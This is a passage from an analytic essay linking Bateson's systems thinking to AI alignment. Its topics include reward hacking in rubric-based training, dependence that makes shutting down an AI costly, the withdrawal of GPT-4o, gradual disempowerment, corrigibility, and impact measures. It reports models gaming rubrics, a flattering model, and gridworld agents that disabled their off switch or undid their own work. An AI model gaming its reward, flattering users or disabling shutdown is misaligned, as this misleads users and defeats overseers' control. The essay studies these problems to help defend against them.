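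This model differs from Bateson's argument in two ways. First, it contains no feedback loops, since the damage comes entirely from a shared limit. Second, the robot may know exactly how much b there is and what b is worth to the human, and it will still use b up because b doesn't count toward its objective, so improving its knowledge of the world would not help. Selective attention applies better to the person who wrote the objective without thinking of b. Bateson's argument helps explain why objectives are incomplete, and the theorem describes what a strong optimizer does with them.

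The paper offers three remedies, each with a condition attached. One is to make the robot keep every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. In the example, this would freeze b at 8, and a could not rise because the whole budget is already in use. It is also hard to hold many attributes constant when nobody has listed them, a difficulty that impact measures try to avoid.

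Another remedy is to let the human change the objective, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. A wasteful robot might destroy a great deal of b for a tiny gain in a, so the only guaranteed protection against it is to switch it off immediately. If the robot wastes nothing, the human can do better by always rewarding the attributes that currently add the most value for the room they take up. In the example, she would reward a until it reached 5, then stop. This works only if the robot changes little between checks. A robot that adds seven units of a between checks would bring a to 9 before she could react, leaving her worse off than at the start. The robot must also not obstruct the change, which is the problem of corrigibility.

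The two remedies work best together. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that the process reaches the best possible state if the robot holds the omitted attributes constant at each stage and the human keeps choosing the most and least valuable attributes for it to trade against each other. But the human then has to know how much every attribute matters, including those outside the current objective, so the guarantee depends on somebody taking a wider view than the robot's goal, as Bateson said it would.

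### Language models trained on checklists

Developers often train language models on open-ended questions with a rubric, a list of criteria for each question. A second model, the verifier, marks which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted share of criteria met becomes the reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on about 12,500 medical questions. Three much stronger models from different companies then compared its answers with those of the original model. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it.

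The detailed results resemble those in the table above. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. In a sample of the rubrics, 90 per cent of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9 per cent to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. Because a reader's patience is limited, completeness trades off against conciseness, much as a trades off against b when they share the ten units.

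This run used the more accurate of two verifiers, so marking errors were not the main problem. With the weaker verifier, overall quality fell more than twice as far. However, all the judges were models, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting. They found a correlation between one-sided rubrics and worse answers, but did not rewrite the rubrics to see whether the decline went away.

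In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and tested it every 20 steps on separate questions, using both the training judge and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. Both judges applied the same criteria, so the gap arose because the training judge was too easy to satisfy, which shows that an objective can include the right criteria and still measure them badly.

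Changing the objective during training helped only partly. Yang and colleagues dropped randomly chosen criteria from the reward at each step, so that the model could not rely on satisfying any one of them. On science questions, the stronger judge's score then fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining a reward model on fresh human feedback also slows over-optimization, but each round helps less.

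### Polio and the bag of tricks

Bateson's own example in London was medicine. Doctors decide to get rid of polio and put money and effort into it. Jonas Salk and others find a vaccine, and the doctors move on to cancer. Bateson argued that medicine ends up as a "bag of tricks", with very little knowledge of the body as a self-correcting system, though he called the tricks an extraordinary achievement and some of them very valuable. In the essay on art, he added that research on polio had ceased, or at best continued only to improve the vaccines.

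Judged by its own goal, this trick has been a great success. When an international campaign set out to eradicate polio in 1988, the disease paralysed an estimated 350,000 people a year, most of them young children. The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) put the global total for 2026 at 48 cases by late October. Pakistan had 31 cases in 2025, against an estimated 20,000 in the early 1990s, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan confirms 5th polio case of 2026* (2026). It had confirmed six cases for 2026 by early October. The remaining cases are proving hard to eliminate. Afghanistan had 42 of the year's cases, twice its total for 2025, and health officials there blamed the rise on the return of refugees from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026).

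Those 48 cases were wild polio, but the vaccine also causes some cases. Most mass campaigns have relied on an oral vaccine made of live, weakened virus, which vaccinated children pass on to others. This is usually harmless and may even spread immunity. But where few children are immune, the weakened virus can circulate for a year or more and regain the ability to paralyse.

The same loop governs both kinds of outbreak. If an infected child would infect R₀ others in a population with no immunity, and a share v of children is immune, each case leads to

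R₀(1 − v)

new ones. For wild polio R₀ is roughly six, so an outbreak dies out once more than five-sixths of children are immune. The weakened virus starts with a lower R₀, but if v is low enough it can also spread, and then it has time to mutate. A campaign that reaches most children stops polio, while one that reaches too few can start an outbreak of its own.

Health agencies misjudged this loop in 2016. Wild type 2 polio had disappeared, so they removed the type 2 strain from the routine oral vaccine to stop that strain from causing paralysis. But vaccine-derived type 2 virus was still circulating in some places, and a growing number of children had no immunity to it. In 2020, vaccine-derived viruses paralysed over 1,000 people. The numbers have since fallen. *Africa moves closer to polio-free future as detections fall 33%, WHO says* (Paul, 2026) reports 183 cases in the WHO's African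 region in 2026, though this figure may include virus found in sewage. If all 183 were paralysed patients, vaccine-derived polio in that region has been nearly four times as common as wild polio worldwide.

A defender of Bateson can reply that he criticized people who pursue a cure for learning too little about the system they are treating, and never denied that the trick would work. Vaccine-derived polio is a good example of a loop that the simple plan "vaccinate, and polio stops" leaves out. The defender can also cite antibiotic resistance, which Bateson listed in the same passage on medicine and which researchers estimate directly caused more than a million deaths in 2019.

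This reply is right about the loop but wrong about the effect of the purpose, because a narrow goal made people study the system more closely. The people who discovered vaccine-derived outbreaks, and who now track them, were trying to get rid of polio. With a target of zero cases, they could not ignore any route by which the virus might return, so they learned to look for it in sewage and to trace outbreaks through its genes. When five African countries ended their outbreaks in 2026, the WHO credited targeted vaccination, investigation of cases and wider environmental surveillance (Ileyemi, 2026, *WHO declares polio outbreaks over in five African countries*).

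Guddemi, who is sympathetic to Bateson, describes Bateson's profound discomfort with the most popular ways of putting things right. That discomfort would have been a poor guide in 1988, because waiting to understand polio fully would have left hundreds of thousands of people paralysed each year. The critique is stronger when applied to what a count of polio cases leaves out. Pakistan ran four nationwide campaigns in 2026, which reached more than 45 million children, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 6th polio case of 2026* (2026). While health workers run such campaigns, they are not giving measles vaccines or delivering babies. The campaigns may well be worth the loss of that other care, but nobody can tell from the polio figures.

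### When a narrow purpose does harm

Leaving something out of a goal is often harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so the top-scoring answer is still the best one. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) holds that a proxy's accuracy matters most among the best answers. For example, a judge who cannot tell bad essays from terrible ones can still award the prize fairly.

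Harm from omission becomes likely when four conditions hold together:

- The goal leaves out something people value.
- Pursuing the goal uses that thing up or damages it, through a shared limit or a loop.
- The omitted thing can fall a long way before anything stops it.
- The pursuit continues past the point where the gains cover the loss, because nobody who can see the loss is able to change the goal in time.

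Polio eradication meets the first condition and partly meets the second, since other health care competes for the same staff. But it has a natural end point, and other people monitor measles and maternal deaths. DDT use met all four conditions for about two decades. The people who noticed the harm to birds did not decide how much to spray.

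## How surroundings come to depend on an intervention

Even people who see the harm and can end it may find that stopping has become harmful too. Bateson explained how this can happen in paragraphs 3 and 4 of the position paper. When something outside a system pushes on a variable that the system holds steady, the change slowly spreads to other variables through a chain of corrections he called second-order homeostasis. He regarded this spreading as a sort of learning, with acclimation and addiction as special cases. Over time, he wrote, the system comes to depend on the push whose effects it at first cancelled.

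Coffee is a familiar example. Caffeine blocks adenosine, a chemical that makes us drowsy, and the brain adapts by becoming more sensitive to adenosine. After a few weeks, the morning cup does little more than make a regular drinker feel normal, and a day without it brings a headache.

### A minimal model

Let x be the departure of a variable from its normal value, u the push and a the adaptation. The variable equals the push minus the adaptation, and at each step the adaptation grows by half the variable:

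xₜ = uₜ − aₜ, aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + ½xₜ.

| Step | Push | Adaptation | Variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Much later | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Push withdrawn | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| One step after that | 0 | 5 | −5 |

Just before the push is withdrawn, the variable is at 0, as it was before anyone pushed. Someone who watched only the variable might conclude that the push no longer had any effect and could safely be removed.

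In this model the rebound is temporary, because it halves at every step. Gradual withdrawal also makes the rebound shallower. If the push falls by 1 at each step, the variable never drops below −2. The total shortfall is 20 whether withdrawal is sudden or gradual, because the adaptation has to fall by 10 and each step reduces it by half of that step's shortfall. Gradual withdrawal therefore helps when a deep shortfall does disproportionate damage, or when the variable can't recover from falling too low, as with animals that die out below a minimum population.

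The rebound lasts longer if adaptation fades more slowly than it builds up. If adaptation grows by half of any excess but shrinks by only a twentieth of any shortfall, the variable takes 14 steps to recover half its fall, instead of one.

Adaptation to an intervention is harmless if nobody ever has to withdraw it, or if the system can tolerate the rebound. People who move to high altitude grow extra red blood cells, and lose them without trouble in the weeks after they come down. Heavy drinkers also adapt, but can have fatal seizures if they stop suddenly. In *Adaptation, acclimation, addiction, remedy, etc*, a note found among his papers after his death, Bateson called adaptation "only another face of addiction". The same equations can describe both, but the decision to withdraw an intervention depends on how severe the rebound would be and how long it would last.

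### Prohibition

Bateson's example was the American ban on making and selling alcohol from 1920 to 1933. By his account, American society reacted to keep the supply of alcohol constant, which created a new profession, the bootlegger. The police system then changed to control the bootleggers. When people began to discuss repeal, one could expect that the bootleggers would certainly want the ban to continue, and that the police might too.

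The supply recovered only in part. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991, from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime, that drinking fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then climbed to 60 or 70 per cent within several years. The historian Lisa McGirr supports the next link in Bateson's chain, arguing in *The War on Alcohol* (2015) that Prohibition greatly enlarged federal policing and prisons, and that much of this growth outlasted the ban.

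The evidence is weakest for the final link, dependence. If the country had adapted as the model describes, repeal should have pushed drinking above its pre-Prohibition level for a while, as legal sales added to the illegal supply. Miron and Zwiebel found that drinking instead stayed about where it had been in the last years of the ban and took roughly a decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level. Bootleggers had an interest in keeping the ban, but they could not save it. Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, and enough states had ratified it by December.

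A policy can become hard to withdraw because withdrawal would hurt many people, or because a few people who profit from it have the power to keep it. Bateson's example of Prohibition illustrates only the interests of those few. Bootleggers depended on Prohibition for their living, but the country did not depend on it as an alcoholic depends on drink.

### An off switch that costs too much to use

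Suppose a hospital installs an AI system that never resists being switched off. In the first week, the staff could switch it off and go back to their old methods. Three years later, the hospital has fewer staff, and some of them have never worked without the system. They can still switch it off, but patients might die if they do.

In the model, withdrawing the push always makes the variable fall by 10. Adaptation changes only where the fall ends, which is at the normal level in the first week and 10 below it after full adaptation. So dependence makes shutdown more harmful only if falling below normal does more harm than losing a gain above it, as it does in a hospital. Suppose the hospital can cope with anything down to −6. It can safely switch the system off at step 1, when the variable would land at −5, but not at step 2, when it would land at −7.5. Overseers who wait that one step for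 better evidence of a fault can no longer safely switch the system off all at once. They could still taper the push, since the hospital can easily cope with −2, but an emergency may not leave time for that.

### Doctors after a period with AI

People may lose skill at a task while a machine helps them with it. The best-known field study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), used records from four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. It covered 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the introduction, examinations were randomly assigned by date to be done with or without AI. The study compared those done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the introduction.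 The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648.

With the AI on, the rate was 25.3 per cent. Taken at face value, this resembles the model, because the AI helped a little but the doctors' own detection had fallen by more, so patients were no better off than before.

There are good reasons not to take the fall in detection at face value. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients differed in age and sex, although the fall remained after adjustment for this. Nobody had recorded how long the doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. Detection also fell most where it had been highest, as would happen if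 some doctors had been lucky in the first period. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, and the rate for the fourteen male doctors fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent.

Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes clinical AI professor Venet Osmani, who cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that an earlier randomized trial found no benefit from this type of AI, which makes it harder to see why doctors would have come to rely on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

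Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no deskilling in a newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
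|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing access to the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. This is consistent with the model, in which the rebound also fades.

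But the Norwegian trial is a weak test of dependence. The AI did not help the experienced doctors, so they had nothing to adapt to. It did help the inexperienced doctors, but they were still learning. Their first and last phases were about seventeen months apart on average, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

### Fractions, puzzles and programmers

Laboratory trials can better separate cause from coincidence. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, let about half of them, chosen at random, use a chatbot, and then removed it without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, the chatbot group solved 57 per cent of those problems and the control group 74 per cent. The chatbot group also skipped more. However, participants had to solve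 three early problems to be included, and weaker participants in the chatbot group could do so by asking the chatbot.

The second experiment tested everyone beforehand. Among 585 people, the gap shrank to 71 versus 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this comparison is less reliable than the main one.

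The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, which is little time to lose a skill. The control group had worked through eleven more problems unaided, and a group that had spent those minutes watching television might have done as badly as the chatbot group. Missed practice is still a drawback of relying on AI, but it differs from losing a skill people already had.

People can also come to depend on an intervention while keeping the skill to do without it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment with 57 experienced software developers that randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. A growing number of developers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI, though a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred some people too. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those METR surveyed held back tasks they did not want to do without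 AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. One developer compared programming the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber.

### The withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Thousands protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying users. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

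Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days of the protest. About 13 per cent described dependence on GPT-4o for work, and about 27 per cent described attachment to it as a companion. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence of how common either was among users. Many posts also included objections to losing the choice of model, a loss that can anger people who don't depend on any model.

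OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o succeeded. It announced the withdrawal on 29 January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February, when only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described users in revolt, partly over the colder personality of GPT-4o's successor, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. In the six months since the first attempt, it had given newer models a warmer style and most people had stopped using GPT-4o. That is roughly what tapering would look like, although OpenAI may also have persisted simply because so few users would be disappointed.

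Some users remained attached to GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from the campaign between August 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that a technically newer model does not necessarily replace the old one for its users. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026) reported that in October 2026 one campaigner asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A month later OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, and *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported similar complaints.

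This matters for safety because people may want to withdraw a model for its faults. OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users, and Wu records that an OpenAI employee later called the model "insufficiently aligned". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. If developers keep the models that users would miss and drop the others, models that create attachment will last longer even if they have no wish to survive.

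### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) extends the worry from products to whole societies. It argues that institutions serve people as well as they do partly because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI does more of this work, institutions have less reason to look after people. Competition pushes firms and states to adopt AI even when their leaders would prefer to wait. Losses of human influence also reinforce one another, since a firm that no longer needs workers can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that suit it. People could lose their influence permanently without any AI system turning hostile or any single breakthrough.

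Bateson described how surroundings come to depend on an intervention. Kulveit and colleagues mainly fear that institutions will stop needing people, but Bateson's mechanism helps explain why nobody would go back to relying on them. A firm that has dismissed its accountants can't give up AI on its own while its competitors keep using it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technical progress would continue uninterrupted during the human decline. That assumption is open to doubt because AI depends on chip factories, power stations and courts that enforce contracts, which might stop functioning if society no longer worked for the people who run them.

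People can also keep influence without being needed for their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that ordinary people won the vote when states needed them, and that nobody knows whether they would keep it if states stopped needing them. Governments that rely on oil revenue are a rough comparison. They need less from their citizens, and many of them are autocracies. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them.

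### Does corrigibility research count the cost of shutdown?

Formal work on corrigibility is mostly about whether an AI system has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, a robot decides whether to let a person switch it off, and switching it off is always worth zero to that person. The zero is a reasonable convention, because only the difference between running and stopping affects the choice. But the game happens only once, so it leaves out the possibility that earlier decisions to keep the robot running make stopping it worse for the person.

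*Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) comes closer. Its conditions for safe control include, roughly, that shutting a system down must not itself do harm, so this research already considers harm from shutdown. Bateson's mechanism adds that this harm can grow even while the AI obeys every instruction, because the people around it adapt. A test of the AI's incentives would miss this because the change happens in the hospital.

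To address a similar dependence, the European Union has since January 2025 required banks to have a plan for leaving any supplier of IT services that support their critical functions. For AI, an overseer could also measure directly how much worse people perform when the system is switched off. Their performance with the AI on is a poor guide to this. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had chosen AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, against 3.86 for those who had not, and their scores while using AI had overestimated how well they would do without it. The Polish clinics switched their AI off on randomly chosen days for a trial. A hospital could do the same as a drill, and compare its results on those days with its results before the AI arrived. If they get worse from one drill to the next, the hospital is losing its ability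 to switch the AI off, and it can rehire or retrain staff while there is still time.

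## Flexibility and impact measures

A hospital that can no longer switch off its AI system has lost some of its ability to change. Bateson called this ability flexibility. He wrote "Ecology and Flexibility in Urban Civilization" for a small conference he chaired in October 1970 with planners from the office of New York's mayor, John Lindsay. In it, he treats flexibility as a resource that a society has to budget, as precious as oil or titanium.

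### Tolerance limits and the acrobat

Following Ashby, Bateson assumed that every variable in a living system has an upper and a lower limit, and that exceeding either leads to discomfort, illness and finally death. The system adapts by moving the variable between these limits. When stress pushes a variable close to a limit, the system becomes "up tight" in that respect, a phrase Bateson borrowed from youth culture. Because the variables are linked, changing the others tends to push the tight one further, so they lose freedom to move too.

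Suppose eight patients arrive at four hospital wards with three spare beds each. If the wards share the patients evenly, each still has one bed free. If one ward closes to admissions, the other three have one free bed between them. If two close, two patients have no bed. Each closure pushes the remaining wards nearer their limit, even though they have done nothing differently. Ashby's law of requisite variety makes a related point in general terms.

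Bateson compared a healthy system to an acrobat on a high wire. The acrobat can stay on the wire only by moving the arms, so tying them down to steady the performance causes a fall. He thought that legislators make this mistake because it is easier to write laws about the details of behaviour than about basic principles. As laws multiply, they restrict the arms and leave the acrobat free to fall. He found it "at least arguable" that the United States had spent a century fixing what should move and loosening what should stay steady, but he offered no measurements.

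Bateson also held that unused freedom disappears. If a variable stays at some middle value for too long, other variables come to depend on its staying there. If a railway's trains always arrive ten minutes early, its managers will be tempted to add a stop, which would leave no slack for a delay. He therefore recommended exercising freedoms as well as protecting them by law.

Flexibility has no value if nobody ever uses it. By Bateson's definition, a telephone exchange is most flexible when it carries no calls. He said that a society should use its flexibility for needed change, but gave no rule for how much to keep. He also called epidemics and famine age-old correctives for overpopulation, and listed the refusal to put up with them among the causes of modern pathologies. However, falling birth rates have since slowed population growth without epidemics or famine.

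### What a feedback loop can't get rid of

Control engineers have proved an exact trade-off that resembles Bateson's. Suppose a feedback loop holds a quantity steady against disturbances that range from slow drifts to quick jolts. Engineers describe how fast a disturbance varies by its frequency ω, in radians per second. At each frequency, the sensitivity |S(ω)| is the error that remains with the loop running, divided by the error there would be without it. A value of 0.1 means that the loop removes nine-tenths of the disturbance, and a value of 2 means that it doubles it. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, showed in the 1940s that for a suitable loop

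∫₀^∞ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0.

Cutting sensitivity tenfold over a band 1 rad/s wide contributes −ln 10, or about −2.3, to the integral, so the other frequencies have to contribute +2.3. Sensitivity can rise tenfold over another 1 rad/s, for example, or 1.26-fold over 10 rad/s. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) reports that the control engineer Gunter Stein called this "conservation of sensitivity dirt", because an engineer who shovels dirt away from one frequency piles it up at another.

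A suitable loop is linear, keeps the same properties over time, and is stable both with and without the feedback. Its response must also fall off fast enough at high frequencies (it needs at least two more poles than zeros). The smooth thermostat described at the start avoids the trade-off because its heater responds instantly to the shortfall, so it reduces disturbances at every frequency. If its sensor lagged behind the room's temperature, it would have to amplify disturbances at some frequencies. Even then the amplification may be small, since spreading it over 1,000 rad/s raises sensitivity by only 0.2 per cent. The integral matters when the loop can act over only a limited range of frequencies.

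Bode's result also differs from Bateson's claim because it concerns one variable disturbed at different speeds, whereas Bateson thought that fixing one variable reduces the freedom of others. In a version of the result for several variables, tighter control of one can worsen control of another, which is closer to what Bateson meant.

The acrobat faces a stricter limit than the thermostat, because a body on a wire falls over if left alone. For such a system the integral equals πp instead of zero, where p measures how fast the body topples. For a one-metre rod balanced on a hand of the same mass, Johansson, in *EL2520 Control Theory and Practice*, gives p as 4.5 rad/s and says that the balancer must respond within 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The integral is then about 14. If all of it has to accumulate below 30 rad/s, disturbances in that range are amplified 1.6-fold on average, and suppressing some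 makes the others worse. A rod four times as long topples half as fast, which halves the integral. In the 1989 talk that *Gunter Stein's Bode Lecture* (2003) introduces, Stein applied this reasoning to the X-29, an experimental aircraft so unstable that its designers needed an exemption from the usual safety margins.

### Lakes, fish and grass

Holling and Meffe (1996) make the ecological version of the argument in *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management*. Managers pick a target, such as a steady catch or a forest without fires, and often hit it at first. But holding the target steady reduces the ecosystem's natural variation, and with it the resilience Holling described in 1973. When a shock comes, the managers respond with more control. Holling and Meffe's proposed "Golden Rule" is that management should keep critical types and ranges of natural variation.

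Forest fires are a familiar case. In 1935 the US Forest Service adopted a policy of putting out every fire by 10 a.m. on the day after it was reported. Frequent small fires had kept many dry pine forests open. Without them, dead wood and young trees built up, and later fires burned hotter. Forests that naturally burn only once in a century or more changed much less. The examples in an excerpt from the book *Panarchy* on AbeBooks include fisheries that collapsed despite a well-developed theory of how to manage them, and dry rangelands where moderate stocking with cattle made drought more damaging.

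Examples like these can't show how often tight control fails, because their authors were looking for failures. Some interventions do succeed. Seattle stopped discharging sewage into Lake Washington in the 1960s, and the lake cleared within about a decade. *The Pathology of Command and Control* adds that the seminal works state the theory inconsistently and informally, which makes it hard to test.

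Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) made one part of it precise in *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* by simulating three ecosystems with and without a manager who smooths out changes over a few years.

| Ecosystem | What the manager smoothed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lake | Phosphorus flowing in | The lake turned murky at a lower average inflow |
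| Fish stock | Environmental shocks, or the yearly catch | The stock collapsed at a lower harvest rate |
| Rangeland | Grass, by managing woody plants | The grass gave way to woodland with fewer cattle |

The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Without random shocks, its water stays clear when phosphorus inflow is below 1.47 grams per square metre a year and becomes permanently murky above 1.84. Smoothing reduced variation in water quality over periods shorter than about six years and increased it over longer ones. Carpenter and colleagues compare this to Bode's law, but note that no equally complete theory exists for nonlinear systems such as lakes.

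Slow variation is more dangerous than fast variation because its effects accumulate. Suppose a lake keeps 80 per cent of any excess phosphorus from one year to the next, and each year's inflow is one unit above or below normal. If high and low years alternate, the excess settles at no more than about 0.6 units. Five high years in a row, starting from no excess, bring it to about 3.4 units. If the lake turns murky at 2 units, only the run of high years does harm, even though no single year's inflow is larger than when the years alternate.

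The result depends on such a threshold, which all three models have. In the version where the manager smoothed the catch, the average catch also rose slightly, which would itself make collapse more likely. There is less evidence from real places. Carpenter and colleagues cite the Goulburn–Broken catchment in Australia, where farmers specialised in high-value crops and coped well with ordinary swings in weather and prices while salt built up in the groundwater. But irrigation raises the water table however steady the harvests are, so the damage there may be due more to the amount of water than to lost variation.

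In other models, more of one kind of protection means less of another, as Bateson expected. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Dr. J. Marty Anderies on natural resource management* (2006) summarizes an analysis of a standard fishery model, in which making a policy more robust to errors about the fish made it less robust to errors about the economics. This evidence supports a narrower rule than Bateson's: smoothing is risky when a system is near a threshold and the smoothing leaves slow swings in place or enlarges them. Seattle avoided the problem by reducing the phosphorus itself.

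### How an impact penalty works

Bateson wanted planners to preserve flexibility, and some alignment researchers have tried to make machines do the same. An impact measure penalizes a machine for changing the world, so the designer has to choose a baseline to compare the world with and a way to measure the difference.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure lost possibilities. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 for impossible to 1 for certain, with an optional discount for the time it takes. If s is the current state, b the baseline state and N the number of possible states, the penalty is

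D = (1/N) Σ_y max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0).

If everything else is ignored, a room with two vases, each either whole or broken, has four possible states. Starting with both whole, the agent can reach all four. Breaking one vase leaves two states reachable, so D is 0.5, and breaking both leaves one, so D is 0.75. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

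The obvious baseline, the world as it was when the agent started, works badly wherever the world changes by itself. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid-world tests, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with this baseline took it off the belt, although doing so had nothing to do with their task. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

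The designer can instead compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. This inaction baseline lets the customer eat, but it can lead the agent to undo its own work, which is called offsetting. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a change. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

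The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the agent has saved the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. To catch delayed harm, such as a vase that breaks three steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the agent must also simulate what follows from each choice. With this baseline, relative reachability passed the sushi and vase tests and a third test in which the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner.

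### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

The best-known alternative measures goals instead of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect towards that goal after taking action a in state s. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, they score an action as

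R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The denominator makes the penalty independent of the units the designer uses to state the goals. The rationale for the penalty is that if the designer got the task wrong, an agent that can still pursue many other goals can probably pursue the right one after a correction. A robot that smashes a factory's equipment, for example, becomes less able to do almost anything people might want there.

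The auxiliary goals need not resemble what people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, usually 30 at a time, and in one test five were enough. They compared several versions of the agent in five small grid worlds, each with one thing the agent should avoid. These were jamming a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

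| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility preservation | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The same, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The same, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
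| The same, penalizing only decreases | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Most of the difference comes from the choice of baseline and from penalizing increases as well as decreases. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it made the same two choices. *Low impact agency* (2023) treats both methods as cases of one general measure. The successful version also had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without such a model disabled the off switch.

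*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a game with randomly generated levels in which damage can spread for many steps. The agent, using a single auxiliary goal that nobody had hand-picked, preserved fragile patterns of cells that an agent without the penalty destroyed.

### The acrobat falls

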